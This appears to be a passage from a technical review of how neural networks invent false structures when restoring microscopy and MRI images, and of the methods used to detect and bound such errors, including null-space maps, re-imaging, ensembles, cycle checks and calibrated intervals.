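Pure denoising has no such null space, because A leaves every pixel unchanged and any change to the sample also changes the expected recording. Noise can still hide the change, and blur makes this worse. If the optics reduce a fine stripe pattern to 1% of its contrast, stripes with a contrast of 50 alter the recording by only 0.5. With noise of about 1, they are practically invisible. Dividing by 0.01 would restore the stripes but also raise the noise to about 100. A network therefore has to guess such patterns almost as much as those in the null space.

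### Maps of hallucinated content

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2021), in *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction*, used the null space to separate hallucinations from other errors. They split an output image into a part that the measurement can determine stably and a null-space part that it can't. For the detector above, the network's output of (10, 0) splits into (5, 5), which the reading determines, and (5, −5), which the network supplied. The true sample, (5, 5), has a null-space part of (0, 0). Subtracting the true null-space part from the network's gives a hallucination map of (5, −5).

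The map counts only pixels where the method has put something into the null space. Under this narrow definition, a simple inversion that adds nothing there has no hallucinations, though it may miss real structures and contain other artefacts.

Bhadra and colleagues tested the maps on simulated MRI scans rather than micrographs. An MRI scanner records an image's spatial frequencies line by line, and skipping lines saves time. The simulation kept a third of the lines, and the skipped frequencies formed the null space. They trained a network on 2,500 images of adult brains, then tested it on 69 more adult images and on 69 images of children with epilepsy. They compared it with two methods that use no training set. One favours smooth regions with sharp edges, and the other fits an untrained network to each scan.

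On adult brains, the trained network hallucinated little and recovered fine structures that the other two methods smoothed away. But on the children's scans, its hallucination maps looked about as bad as those of the other methods, and in the regions where it hallucinated, its images resembled the truth less than the untrained network's. The children's scans also came from different machines, so the experiment can't separate the effects of anatomy and equipment.

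An ordinary error map, which is the output minus the true image, often highlighted different places from the hallucination map. In one adult scan, all three methods produced a distinct false structure that appeared in the error map but not in the hallucination map. The researchers had distorted the simulated measurements to imitate a faulty model of the scanner, and this kind of fault can create false structures without any contribution from the prior.

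A null-space map requires the true image, so it can't detect hallucinations in new data. It is useful for comparing methods on simulated samples, or on real samples that a laboratory can also measure completely.

### Limits for familiar images

The network still made some errors on Bhadra and colleagues' adult images, which came from the same source as the training set. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain conditions no network can avoid hallucinating, however well trained.

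Their proof starts from a set of realistic images, which contains every image that the true sample might have. The measurement adds noise smaller than a fixed limit. Several realistic images may be able to produce the same measurement, and together they form its feasible set. Let D be the distance between the two members that differ most, and choose any size η below D/2. The theorem then applies to a network that meets these conditions:

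- Its outputs are realistic.
- Each output agrees with the measurement to within the noise.
- If it returns several outputs for one measurement, they differ from one another by no more than η.

For any such network, the feasible set contains at least one true image on which the network hallucinates a detail of size η, meaning its output is within η of an image with the false detail and at least η away from the truth. A network also hallucinates if its outputs are realistic and stay within η of a single image regardless of the noise, even if they don't agree with the measurement. Making a network less sensitive to noise therefore doesn't protect against hallucination.

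Suppose a sample is either a filament, (10, 0), or diffuse, (5, 5). Both give a reading of 10, and they lie √50, or about 7.1, apart. Any single output must be at least 3.5 away from one of them. The midpoint, (7.5, 2.5), is equally close to both but resembles neither. A network that returns only realistic images must output one or the other, and its error is about 7.1 whenever it outputs the wrong one.

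A restoration network can invent structures even when its input images are in-distribution. If 90% of the samples are filaments and 10% are diffuse, a network that always chooses the filament is wrong 10% of the time, even when the test samples have the same mix as the training samples. Distribution shift changes this error rate. In a new experiment where 80% of the samples are diffuse, the same network would be wrong 80% of the time, although each individual image resembles the training images.

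The theorem shows that some possible sample causes a hallucination, but it doesn't show how often this happens, and such samples might be extremely rare. It also assumes a strict upper limit on the noise. The noise in photon and electron counts has no such limit and depends on the signal, so the result applies only approximately to most microscope images. Iagaru and colleagues name microscopy as an application, but their experiments use other kinds of image.

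The theorem doesn't apply to a system that breaks one of its conditions. Such a system might return a blurred average, which is unrealistic but doesn't invent a sharp detail, or it might return both the filament and the diffuse sample. To get a single sharp, reliable image, a laboratory has to shrink the feasible set with a better measurement. In the example, recording the two pixels separately would distinguish the filament from the diffuse sample. A better measurement often requires more light or more electrons, and *From Conventional Image Processing to Artificial Intelligence in Electron Microscopy* notes that a higher electron dose can damage the specimen.

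The same mathematics also limits how bad a hallucination can be. If a network's outputs are realistic and agree with the measurements, a hallucinated detail can't be larger than the largest D for any measurement, and it can change the noise-free measurement by at most twice the noise limit. A large false structure that would have been obvious in the recording is therefore a sign that the network's output doesn't match its input.

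An experiment with handwritten digits illustrates the role of noise. Iagaru and colleagues blurred and shrank the images, then trained networks to restore them, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. Without noise, no two images had the same small version, so each small version could have come from only one of them. The network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including digits it had never seen. Networks trained with noise hallucinated, and more so at the higher of two noise levels. The small versions of the most similar images were 0.2 to 0.4 apart, while the noise levels were 0.3 and 0.6, so noise could easily hide the difference. However, handwritten digits share most of their strokes, so an unfamiliar cell structure may be much harder to restore than an unfamiliar digit.

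### False atoms in electron micrographs

The best-documented invented structures in these microscopy studies are platinum atoms. Chemists use platinum nanoparticles on a cerium oxide support as a catalyst, and the reactions happen at a few atoms on each particle's surface. An electron microscope can show these atoms as columns, which are rows of atoms that look like bright spots when viewed end-on. The surface can rearrange within milliseconds, so the microscope has to record very short exposures.

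Vincent, Manzorro and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and Evaluating Deep Neural Network-based Denoising for Nanoparticle TEM Images*, recorded 40 frames per second. Each pixel in the empty region around the particle received an average of 0.45 electrons per frame, so about 64% of those pixels would record none. Adding 40 frames together makes the atomic columns clear but blurs any change that lasts less than a second.

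No clean version of such a frame exists, so the researchers trained their network on simulations. They built 855 atomic models of particles on supports and simulated each at 21 focus settings, which gave 17,955 images. They usually trained on about 5,500 of these, with artificial electron noise added. On simulated test images, the network's average squared error was about one-sixteenth of the next best network's.

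They then tested it on 44 new models with altered surfaces, for example with an atom missing from a column or an extra atom at a new site. They simulated 308 clean images from these models and gave each 25 different patterns of random noise, making 7,700 noisy images. Software located the columns in each denoised image and compared them with those in the clean version.

The network recovered the columns inside the particle almost perfectly but did less well at the surface. In one example, it drew three surface columns that were absent from the clean image. With a different noise pattern on the same clean image, it recovered the surface exactly. Vincent and colleagues suspect that electrons sometimes cluster by chance in a way that resembles an atom.

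The companion paper, *Deep Denoising for Scientific Discovery* (Mohan, Manzorro and colleagues, 2020), examined 25,732 surface regions from about 1,550 denoised simulations. It reports 2,457 false columns and 2,368 missing ones, and describes such errors as quite rare. If the remaining 20,907 regions contain correctly recovered columns, 10.5% of the surface columns in the denoised images were false. That is about 1.6 per image, a high rate for a study of individual surface atoms.

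The errors could be especially misleading in a movie. Each frame has its own random noise, so a false column may appear in one frame and vanish in the next, as a real atom would if it moved. Members of the same group have since used deep denoising to study how nanoparticle surfaces move, in work that *Machine Learning Pipeline for Denoising Low Signal-To-Noise Ratio* (2025) cites. The simulated tests show why a column that appears in a single frame is weak evidence of movement.

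Network design had a strong effect on these errors. Two networks that perform well on photographs drew phantom columns in empty space and left gaps inside the crystal. They estimate each pixel from a surrounding region only 41 or 45 pixels wide, about a quarter of a nanometre, which is too small to show how the atoms are arranged. Mohan and colleagues found that widening the region from 45 to 221 pixels, with a similar number of adjustable parameters, cut the squared error by a factor of about 3.6, but made almost no difference on photographs.

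These tests mainly measured the effect of noise, because the focus settings were within the range of the training images. In separate experiments on distribution shift, the network performed well on new particle shapes and surface defects, but much worse on images with a magnification or rotation outside the training range. Focus also affected performance because it determines whether columns appear bright or dark. Networks trained on bright columns performed well on dark ones, but a network trained on dark columns performed poorly on bright ones.

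A network can also draw a real column of atoms in the wrong place. *Deep convolutional neural networks to restore single-shot electron microscopy images* (2023) describes a network's output at an edge dislocation, a defect where an extra layer of atoms ends inside a crystal. At a low electron dose, the columns were hardly recognisable in the raw image. The network drew a clearly visible column near the defect, but the data were insufficient to determine its position. At higher doses the network placed the column correctly, so it was not simply continuing the crystal's regular pattern. The sharpness of the restored column did not reflect the uncertainty in its position.

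Confirming a restored detail in a real specimen usually requires another measurement. Park, Na and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning enables reference-free isotropic super-resolution for volumetric fluorescence microscopy*, made one to check a network that sharpens images along the depth axis. They imaged mouse brain tissue, rotated it by 90 degrees and imaged it again, so that the blurred direction in the first recording was sharp in the second. One branch of a nerve cell was 6.04 micrometres wide in the blurred direction. The network reduced this to 1.76 micrometres, close to the 1.71 measured in the sharp direction. Branches that appeared only after restoration also matched branches in the rotated recording.

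This network had learned from sharp views of the same tissue, so its prior suited the sample. Park and colleagues warn that methods trained with a fixed model of the blur may perform poorly if that model is wrong, which is a risk for CARE because its slices are blurred artificially. Their check was also imperfect, since the two recordings had different imaging conditions and might not have lined up exactly.

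### Why image-quality scores miss false structures

Developers often judge restored images by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE)

M is the highest possible brightness, and MSE is the squared error averaged over all pixels. A higher PSNR means a smaller average error. The score doesn't depend on where the errors are or whether they form a recognisable object.

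A false atomic column can change an image's PSNR too little for the score alone to reveal it. If an image has a million pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.001 gives a PSNR of 30 dB. A false column that adds an error of 0.3 to each of 200 previously accurate pixels raises the MSE by 200 × 0.09 / 1,000,000, or 0.000018, which lowers the PSNR by only 0.08 dB. Mohan and colleagues' best network had an average PSNR of 42.87 dB. At that level, the same false column would lower the PSNR by 1.3 dB, which is still less than the standard deviation of 1.45 dB between their test images.

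Mohan and colleagues showed that PSNR and SSIM can miss an added or missing atom. They made three copies of a clean image, one unchanged, one with an extra atom and one with an atom removed, and added the same slight level of noise to each. The two scores barely differed between the copies. PSNR also understated a real improvement in Park and colleagues' simulations of tangled tubes. Restoration reduced the average error in tube width from 2.95 pixels to 0.61, but raised PSNR by only about 2 dB.

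Overall ratings by people can have the same weakness. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study of accelerated MRI scans processed with a commercial network. Image quality was rated good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts. Some of these may have come from the faster scanning rather than the network.

Local errors are easier to detect when the measurement covers a smaller region. Bhadra and colleagues found that SSIM was clearly lower within the regions their maps had marked than in the rest of the image. Iagaru and colleagues likewise restrict their error measure to a chosen region.

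Researchers can also score the objects they want to study. Vincent and colleagues used precision, the share of columns in the denoised image that are real, and recall, the share of real columns that appear in the denoised image. They calculated both separately for the surface and the interior. Suppose a particle has 100 columns, 15 of them at the surface, and the network recovers all 100 but adds three false ones at the surface. Precision is 100/103, or 97%, for the whole particle, but only 15/18, or 83%, at the surface, where the chemical reactions take place.

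## Checking a restored image without the true image

Precision and recall require a list of the real atomic columns, which researchers have for a simulated particle but not for a new specimen. They do have the recording, the network and usually a model of the optics. With these they can test whether a restored image agrees with the recording, whether several restorations agree with one another, and whether the output changes when they feed it back into the network. They can also train a detector on examples of hallucinations, or image a doubtful region again.

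### Re-imaging the output

A restored image x̂ predicts what the instrument should have recorded, namely Ax̂. Subtracting this prediction from the actual recording, y = Ax + n, gives the residual

y − Ax̂ = A(x − x̂) + n

If the restoration is correct, the residual contains only noise. Clear structure in the residual means that the restored image contradicts the recording.

In pure denoising, the residual is the noisy image minus the denoised one. Suppose a network deletes a filament that is one pixel wide and 50 pixels long, where the camera collected an average of 12 photons per pixel against a background of 10. At any single pixel, the missing 2 photons are fewer than the noise of about ±3.5. But over the whole filament, the noisy image contains about 600 photons and the denoised image 500, while the noise in the total is only about ±24. Averaging the residual along lines can therefore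 reveal the deletion.

The best-known version of this check comes from super-resolution fluorescence microscopy, which can produce false structures even without a neural network. In localisation microscopy, the fluorescent labels blink, so each camera frame shows only some of them. Software finds the centre of each blurred spot and plots the centres from thousands of frames. If two spots overlap, the software may place both labels between their true positions.

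In *NanoJ-SQUIRREL*, Culley, Albrecht and colleagues (2018) compare a super-resolution image with an ordinary, blurrier image of the same region. Their program, SQUIRREL, aligns the two images, blurs the super-resolution image and scales its brightness to match the ordinary one as closely as possible, and maps the remaining difference at each pixel. To test it, they simulated an ordinary image of microtubules and a super-resolution image with one filament missing, and the error map clearly marked the gap. In real images, the errors were largest where filaments crossed.

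SQUIRREL can't check details much finer than the ordinary image resolves. Culley and colleagues simulated rings of eight molecules and found a limit of about 150 nanometres (nm). To see why, suppose the optics blur each point into a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 nm, and the software draws two molecules 60 nm apart where the sample has one spot of twice the brightness. After re-blurring, the peak is only 4% too low. If the brightest pixel collected 100 photons, the difference is 4 photons, which is less than the noise of ±10.

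Fitting the blur can hide errors too. A fibre with a bell-shaped profile of 40 nm (again a standard deviation) appears 108 nm wide through the same optics. If the software draws the fibre only 10 nm wide, a fitted blur of 107 nm instead of 100 nm makes the two images match. SQUIRREL's users can avoid this by supplying a measured blur.

Marsh, Costello and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-diffraction error mapping for localisation microscopy images*, also object to comparing brightness. One molecule may blink many times and another not at all, so the brightness of a super-resolution image doesn't reliably reflect the amount of label, and SQUIRREL counts the mismatch as an error. Their program, HAWKMAN, builds a second super-resolution image from the same frames after a filtering step that removes the bias caused by overlapping spots but reduces precision somewhat. It then converts both images to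 black and white and compares their shapes at several levels of blur.

Marsh and colleagues compared the programs on real images of crowded microtubules. The reconstruction that allowed several molecules per blurred spot was visibly better than the one that assumed only one.

| Reconstruction | SQUIRREL correlation | SQUIRREL error | HAWKMAN sharpening score | HAWKMAN structure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
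| One molecule per spot | 0.911 | 68.99 | 0.834 | 0.825 |
| Several molecules per spot | 0.911 | 69.07 | 0.841 | 0.897 |

SQUIRREL gave the two images almost equal scores because the same brightness mismatch dominated both error maps. HAWKMAN's structure score separated them, but its other score hardly did. HAWKMAN only checks the software's analysis of the frames, so it can't detect a label that attached to the wrong part of the cell.

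*No-Reference Hallucination Assessment for AI-Reconstructed Fluorescence Microscopy Image*, a preprint, applies re-imaging to the output of neural networks. Its method, HallAssess, degrades the restored image with a simulation of the microscope and compares the result with the network's input. The preprint tests it on denoising and super-resolution, using images from confocal microscopes and from structured illumination microscopes, which project striped light to capture finer detail.

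None of these comparisons can detect invented structure that lies in the null space of the measurement, because it leaves the residual unchanged. In the earlier two-pixel example, a restored image that shows a filament (10, 0) instead of the true diffuse sample (5, 5) would pass even with a noiseless recording and a perfect model of the optics.

A good re-imaging score is also weaker evidence if the software has already optimised it. *Fluorescence radial fluctuation enables two-photon super-resolution microscopy* mentions eSRRF, a program that sets its processing parameters partly by SQUIRREL's assessment. Similarly, a restoration program that adjusts each output until it matches the recording will always pass the re-imaging check, regardless of what it has added in the null space.

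### Disagreement between restorations

Comparing several restorations of the same recording can reveal uncertainty that re-imaging misses. CARE's developers use two signals. Each network can predict a range of likely values for every pixel, and an ensemble of separately trained networks shows where the predictions differ. The total variance at a pixel is

average of the networks' own variances + variance between their predictions

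If two networks predict 10 ± 1 and 4 ± 1, their predicted variances average 1 and the variance between their predictions is 9. If both predict 7 ± 3, the average predicted variance is 9 and the variance between predictions is 0. The total variance is similar, but in the first case the networks learned different rules, while in the second both predictions indicate that the recording is ambiguous.

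Separately trained networks start from different random parameters and process the training images in different orders. When the training images provide little information about the correct output for an input, these differences can lead to different restorations, as with the fly-wing images that CARE networks restored in visibly different ways. Ensembles are therefore most useful for such inputs.

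They are much less useful where training taught every network the same wrong answer. Suppose each network's output is the true value plus a shared error b and an independent error with variance v. The variance between networks estimates v and contains no information about b. Averaging M networks gives an expected squared error of

b² + v/M

so a larger ensemble removes the independent error but leaves the shared one. For example, if the true brightness is 5 and five networks output 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, they vary by a standard deviation of only 0.16 but are all wrong by about 5.

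This can easily happen when the networks share their training images and loss. In the two-pixel example, better training brings every network closer to (10, 0), so their outputs agree more closely, even when the sample is diffuse.

Conventional software has the same problem. Marsh and colleagues point out that most localisation programs pull overlapping molecules together in similar ways, so comparing their outputs has limited value. Fourier ring correlation, a standard measure of resolution, splits one dataset into two images and tests how finely they agree. Both images contain the same bias, and biased positions scatter less, so the measured resolution improves.

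A generative model can produce many restorations of one image. Seitz and Liu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Localization Microscopy by Variational Diffusion*, trained one on simulated pairs of blurred images and sharp maps of the molecules. To restore a new image, the model starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, with the blurred image as a second input. Starting from different noise can produce a different map.

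On simulated images, some spots appeared in one sample but not in another, which showed uncertainty about how many molecules were present. Spot positions also varied more in crowded images. In one image of 100 molecules, spots whose positions varied more across ten samples tended to have larger errors. This relationship would be useful to users, but a single simulated image is weak evidence that it holds generally.

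Seitz and Liu also imaged DNA nanorulers, which carry fluorescent marks 94 nm apart. For one elongated spot, they drew 100 samples and fitted two positions, which were 87.1 nm apart. They suggest that the shorter distance arose because the blurred image had lost information or because the simulated blur differed from the real one. An incorrect simulated blur would affect every sample, so the spread between samples may not reveal the error. They acknowledge that the spread mainly reflects ambiguity in the recording.

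In the two-pixel example, a generative model trained on filaments would return (10, 0) in about 60% of samples and (0, 10) in about 40%. The variation between samples shows that the filament's position is uncertain, but (5, 5) would never appear because the training set contained nothing like it.

An alternative structure may also fail to appear if too few samples are drawn. If its probability is 10%, there is about a 35% chance that none of ten independent samples will show it. With 100 samples, that chance falls to about 0.003%.

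### Running the network and the optics in cycles

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cycle Consistency-based Uncertainty Quantification of Neural Networks in Inverse Imaging Problems*, extend re-imaging into a loop. They restore the recording, pass the result through the model of the optics, restore that simulated recording, and repeat. If g is the network, the steps are

x̂₀ = g(y), x̂₁ = g(Ax̂₀), x̂₂ = g(Ax̂₁), …

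and the drift at cycle *n* is dₙ = ‖x̂ₙ − x̂ₙ₋₁‖. AQuA, a detector for virtual staining, also uses cycles.

The drift can carry information about the unknown error e = ‖x̂₀ − x‖. Huang and colleagues assume that the network restores every true image perfectly from its noise-free recording, and that one cycle increases the distance between two nearby images by at most a factor L. They then prove that

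dₙ ≤ (L + 1) · Lⁿ⁻¹ · e

so a large drift implies a large error. They also derive lower bounds that shrink or grow exponentially with the number of cycles, which leads them to fit

dₙ ≈ ε · kⁿ + b

Here ε represents uncertainty, b represents bias, and k describes how quickly the drift shrinks or grows.

Suppose the true brightness of a pixel is 20, the network outputs 28, and each cycle halves the error. The outputs are 28, 24, 22 and 21, so the drifts are 4, 2 and 1. The fit gives k = 0.5, b = 0 and ε = 8, which happens to equal the original error. If each cycle instead left 80% of the error, the first two drifts would be 1.6 and 1.28, and the fit would give ε = 2 for the same error of 8. The fitted ε is therefore only indirect evidence of the error.

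Huang and colleagues fit the same kind of curve to the simulated recordings, which gives them two values of ε and two of b. They add a fifth number, the mismatch between the real recording and the first simulated one, which is what ordinary re-imaging uses. On blurred photographs of a single scene, a linear model predicted the restoration error from these five numbers. It explained 97% of the variation in error across the images used to fit it, and 81% across images with a different type of noise. Huang and colleagues caution that such a model may not work when the images vary more in content.

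To flag bad inputs, they gave the five numbers to a small classifier based on decision trees and trained it on clean and noisy versions of blurred photographs. On new images with the same type of noise, its accuracy was 0.850, compared with 0.845 for ResNet-50, a much larger model. On a new type of noise, the classifier scored 0.980 and ResNet-50 scored 0.845. But the paper lists identical results for ResNet-50 on both types of noise, to three decimals in all nine entries. This looks like a copying error, so the classifier's advantage on new noise is uncertain.

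The test closest to microscopy used three networks that increase resolution fourfold. One specialised in anime drawings, one in human faces, and one in brightfield images of H&E-stained lung, breast and kidney tissue. For each network, the researchers trained a detector on clean and noisy images of the kind that network specialised in, then tested whether the detector flagged the other two kinds.

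The anime network's detector identified tissue images as OOD with an accuracy of 0.971 and faces with 0.891. On OOD images, the tissue network's detector had an accuracy of 0.743 and the face network's had 0.809. All three detectors accepted more than 85% of familiar images.

This shift is very easy to detect, since even average colour might separate a tissue section from a cartoon or a face. Yet the detector for the tissue network, the one relevant to a pathologist, missed about a quarter of the foreign images. A more realistic test would use tissue from another laboratory, an unfamiliar organ or a different stain. The labels also recorded only the kind of image, so high accuracy doesn't show that the detector can distinguish a good restoration from a hallucinated one.

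Cycles don't solve the null-space problem either. In the two-pixel example, the optics turn the false filament back into a reading of 10 and the network draws the same filament again, so the drift is zero in every cycle. The proof doesn't cover this case because its assumption of perfect restoration can't hold when two possible samples produce the same recording. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss hallucinations from advanced networks whose output looks realistic.

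### Detectors trained on artificial hallucinations

A detector trained to recognise hallucinations might find some that are consistent with the recording. Training one requires many labelled examples, and labelling is difficult. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) asked two experts to mark hallucinated patches in 50 images, and the experts agreed poorly (Cohen's kappa of 0.30).

Kim and colleagues therefore made hallucinations deliberately, using brain MRI scans instead of micrographs. They degraded 1,450 high-quality images to imitate a weaker scanner, then restored them with a generative model. At each step, the model normally moves its output towards agreement with the degraded scan. Their method, HalluGen, pushes chosen patches away from agreement, which creates structures that contradict the scan. To create hallucinations that are consistent with the scan, it keeps the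 agreement but pushes the patches away from the true image. They restored each scan in both of these ways and once normally, which gave 4,350 images.

As intended, the contradictory hallucinations fit the measurement worse than the consistent ones. Within the altered patches, the squared mismatch with the measurement was 0.039 for contradictory hallucinations and 0.003 for consistent ones, compared with 0.006 for ordinary restorations. Two experts who tried to pick out the hallucinated images were right 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

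The researchers then trained a network to detect hallucinations from the restored image and the measurement, without the true image.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Artificial hallucinations that contradict the measurement | 0.91 |
| Artificial hallucinations that agree with it | 0.77 |
| Real outputs of three restoration networks | 0.73 |

The AUC of 0.77 is well above chance, although re-imaging barely helps with this kind. The detector must have used other evidence, such as what a normal brain looks like or traces left by HalluGen. Knowledge of normal brains is another prior, so it could cause errors on unusual anatomy. Traces of HalluGen would be useless on the output of other networks, but the result on real outputs shows that at least some of what the detector learned carries over.

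That last test used 300 manually labelled images. If those labels were as unreliable as the patch labels, the 0.73 result could understate the detector's ability. They may be more reliable, though, because labelling whole images was easier than the experts' task of marking patches.

A fluorescence laboratory would have to train its own detector, but HalluGen has difficulty creating convincing hallucinations in smooth regions because its generative model smooths them away. Fluorescence images often have large dark backgrounds, where a false spot could pass for a real molecule. HalluGen would supply few training examples of this kind of error, which also includes the phantom atoms that some denoising networks produced in empty space.

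### Calibrated intervals

A program can learn how large its errors usually are instead of learning from labelled hallucinations. *CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) does this for image features rather than pixels. It describes an image with wavelets, which are small patterns of different sizes, or shearlets, which also come in many directions. A thin line then appears as a few strong features instead of hundreds of separate pixels.

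For each feature, CHEM uses images whose true values are known to set an interval around the network's prediction. The interval should contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The hallucination score is how far the true value falls outside the interval, up to a fixed maximum. If the network predicts 8 with an interval of 5 to 11, and the true value is 2, the score is 3. If the true value is 6, the score is zero because 6 is inside the interval.

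CHEM found a trade-off between accuracy and hallucination in experiments on galaxy images and everyday photographs. It also found that networks with similar accuracy can hallucinate to different degrees. A laboratory could use CHEM's score to choose between restoration networks, but not to check a restoration of a new specimen, because computing the score requires the true image.

Ye, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Learned, Uncertainty-driven Adaptive Acquisition for Photon-Efficient Scanning Microscopy*, calibrate intervals that work on new images. Their denoising network estimates each pixel's brightness and gives a lower and an upper bound. In training, the loss for the upper bound penalises an underestimate 19 times as heavily as an equal overestimate, so the network learns a bound that the true brightness should exceed only 5% of the time. The loss for the lower bound reverses this weighting,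 so the true brightness should fall below that bound only 5% of the time.

The learned bounds may be too narrow, so the researchers rescale all the intervals by one factor. They choose the smallest factor for which the average share of true pixel values outside the intervals, over N calibration images, is at most

α − (1 − α)/N

where α is the share they are willing to accept on new images. With α = 10% and the 34 calibration images they used for one dataset, the limit is 7.4%. The stricter limit allows for the small number of images.

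This guarantee is an average over pixels and images. An image 512 pixels wide and high has about 262,000 pixels, so 26,000 could lie outside their intervals without violating the guarantee. A false filament covering a few hundred pixels is well within that limit. The guarantee also holds only if new images come from the same source as the calibration images. After a distribution shift, the laboratory has to collect new calibration images paired with true images.

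### Scanning doubtful regions again

Ye and colleagues use the width of the intervals to decide where to measure again. Their method is for scanning microscopes, which light a sample one point at a time and can in principle return to chosen points. The microscope first makes one fast, noisy scan, and the network denoises it. The microscope then rescans only the pixels with wide intervals, and the network combines the old and new measurements. This can continue for up to 19 rescans.

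Collecting more photons can reveal differences that were hidden by noise. Two structures that give 10 and 12 photons per scan are hard to tell apart after one scan. After 20 scans, the totals are 200 and 240, and the difference of 40 is nearly three times the noise of ±14.

In a two-photon image, the network produced a horizontal structure that was absent from the reference, an average of 50 noisy scans. In a multiphoton image of mouse tissue, it produced a false dark region. Both errors were in regions of high uncertainty, and both disappeared when the network received more scans. These examples show that the method can flag hallucinations, but not what share of them it flags.

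The amount of light saved depends heavily on the sample. In a sparse confocal image, the program rescanned 6% of the pixels and removed a hallucination, while a dense multiphoton image needed 80%. Ye and colleagues report that this reduces the light dose by factors of 16.7 and 1.25, but these figures (1/0.06 and 1/0.8) leave out the initial full scan. If we count that scan and assume 19 rescans at the same percentages, the factors are about 9.3 and 1.2.

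The researchers simulated the rescans in software by selecting pixels from scans they had already recorded. The samples were motionless and did not noticeably bleach. In living tissue, a structure could move between scans, and the network might then combine measurements of different things. The statistical guarantee also covers only the first scan, because later measurements come from pixels chosen for their high uncertainty, though Ye and colleagues found that this had little practical effect.

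A more serious problem is that the microscope doesn't rescan a hallucination if the network is confident about it. The intervals tend to be wider at bright pixels, where photon noise is larger, and in one experiment the later rescans covered only bright areas. If the network has erased a dim filament and left a dark background, the program may never select that region for rescanning. An operator could test for this by also rescanning a random sample of confident regions. If 100 such regions showed no hallucinations, the true rate among confident regions would probably be below 3%.

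Even this test would miss errors in the null space, because repeating the same measurement doesn't change A. Finding them requires a different measurement, such as one with smaller pixels. For blur along the depth axis, it could be a scan of the rotated sample, like the one Park and colleagues made.

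## Predicted fluorescence in cell types and drug treatments not seen in training

Virtual staining predicts a fluorescent label in cultured cells from a brightfield image, without any dye, whereas a restoration network starts from a poor image of the label itself. Conventional staining usually kills the cells, so biologists can stain a culture only once, but they can photograph unstained cells repeatedly for hours or days. The predicted label is hard to check against the brightfield input because no simple optical model turns a fluorescence image back into a brightfield one.

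### What a brightfield image reveals

To make training data, a laboratory photographs the same cells in brightfield and in fluorescence, and the network learns to turn the first image into the second. Let x be the brightfield image, y the true brightness of the label at one pixel, and ŷ(x) the prediction. If the loss is squared error, the expected error is

average of Var(y | x) + average of (ŷ(x) − E[y | x])²

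where E[y | x] and Var(y | x) are the mean and variance of the label's brightness among all cells that would give the same brightfield image. The variance is the part of the label that brightfield leaves undetermined, and no network can reduce it. The other term measures how far the network falls short of the best possible prediction, which suitable training data can improve. A network usually falls further short on an unfamiliar cell type. A drug can also change which label brightness goes with a given brightfield appearance, so that a rule learned on untreated cells becomes wrong.

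Suppose spots of DNA damage have a brightness of 100 on a background of 0 and cover 5% of a nucleus, and the brightfield image contains no information about where they are. A network that minimises squared error should output 5 everywhere, which looks like a faint haze. One that minimises absolute error should output 0 everywhere, so every spot disappears. A generative adversarial network (GAN), which is also trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, may draw sharp spots in arbitrary places.

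In *Label-free prediction of cell painting from brightfield images*, Cross-Zamirski, Mouchet and colleagues (2022) predicted all five Cell Painting channels, some much less accurately than others. The pixel correlation between predicted and real images was 0.92 for RNA and 0.90 for DNA, but at best 0.74 for mitochondria. In the channel that shows actin, the Golgi and the outer membrane together, their networks reproduced the membrane but not the actin filaments or the Golgi. The researchers suspect that brightfield images don't contain usable information about structures less than two pixels wide.

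Brightfield images can still contain information about what a drug does. Harrison, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the utility of brightfield image data for mechanism of action prediction*, trained classifiers to recognise ten ways drugs act on cells. The macro-F1 score was 0.751 with brightfield and 0.766 with real Cell Painting images. But the two kinds of image sometimes carried different information. For one compound, accuracy was 89% with brightfield and 4% with Cell Painting, apparently because the brightfield classifier used small vesicles that Cell Painting does not stain. A virtual stain is useful because it makes the information in a brightfield image easier to see and measure.

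### Scoring pixels, cells and features

*Can Virtual Staining for High-Throughput Screening Generalize?* (Tonks, Hood and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test under biological shift. The test used 772,416 images from drug screens at the pharmaceutical company GSK, covering six cell lines each from lung, ovarian and breast. The networks predicted stains for nuclei, cytoplasm and DNA damage.

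The researchers divided the wells into two conditions by treatment. Non-toxic wells contained only the solvent or one of the three lowest doses of a candidate drug. Toxic wells contained one of the three highest doses, or a drug known to make cells self-destruct. Some cells in the toxic wells may therefore have looked healthy.

Tonks and colleagues trained 54 copies of a GAN called Pix2PixHD, three for each combination of cell type, condition and stain, each from a different random starting point. They ran 243 tests on plates not used in training. In each test, they compared the model with a baseline trained on the same cell type and condition as the test images.

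They scored the predictions at three levels. At the pixel level, they compared predicted and real images with PSNR and SSIM. At the cell level, they ran Cellpose on both images and compared the outlines. The Jaccard index is the area two outlines share divided by the area they cover together. For the F1 score, a cell counts as found if its Jaccard index reaches 0.7.

At the feature level, they used CellProfiler to measure the size, brightness, texture and other properties of each cell. They selected the 20 most informative of 209 features and calculated

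N-MAE = average |predicted value − real value| / standard deviation of the real values

If a feature follows a bell curve, assigning the average value to every cell gives an N-MAE of about 0.8, so a virtual stain must score below that to be useful for measuring individual cells.

A prediction can pass one level of evaluation and fail the next. If a network draws every nucleus with a radius of 9 pixels instead of 10, the Jaccard index is 0.81 and every nucleus counts as found in the F1 score, but every area is 19% too small. If real nuclear areas vary with a standard deviation of 20%, the N-MAE for area is 0.95, which is worse than assigning every nucleus the average area. The error might still do little harm in a screen that only compares treated with untreated wells, because it shrinks the nuclei in both by the same proportion.

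### Healthy cells as training data for damaged ones

Tonks and colleagues first tested the models on toxic wells of a cell type seen in training. Surprisingly, models trained on non-toxic wells had better PSNR, Jaccard and F1 scores than models trained on toxic wells, for all three cell types and all three stains. SSIM and N-MAE were also better in most cases. They describe an exception in the cytoplasm of lung cells, where the pixel and cell scores improved but the features got worse.

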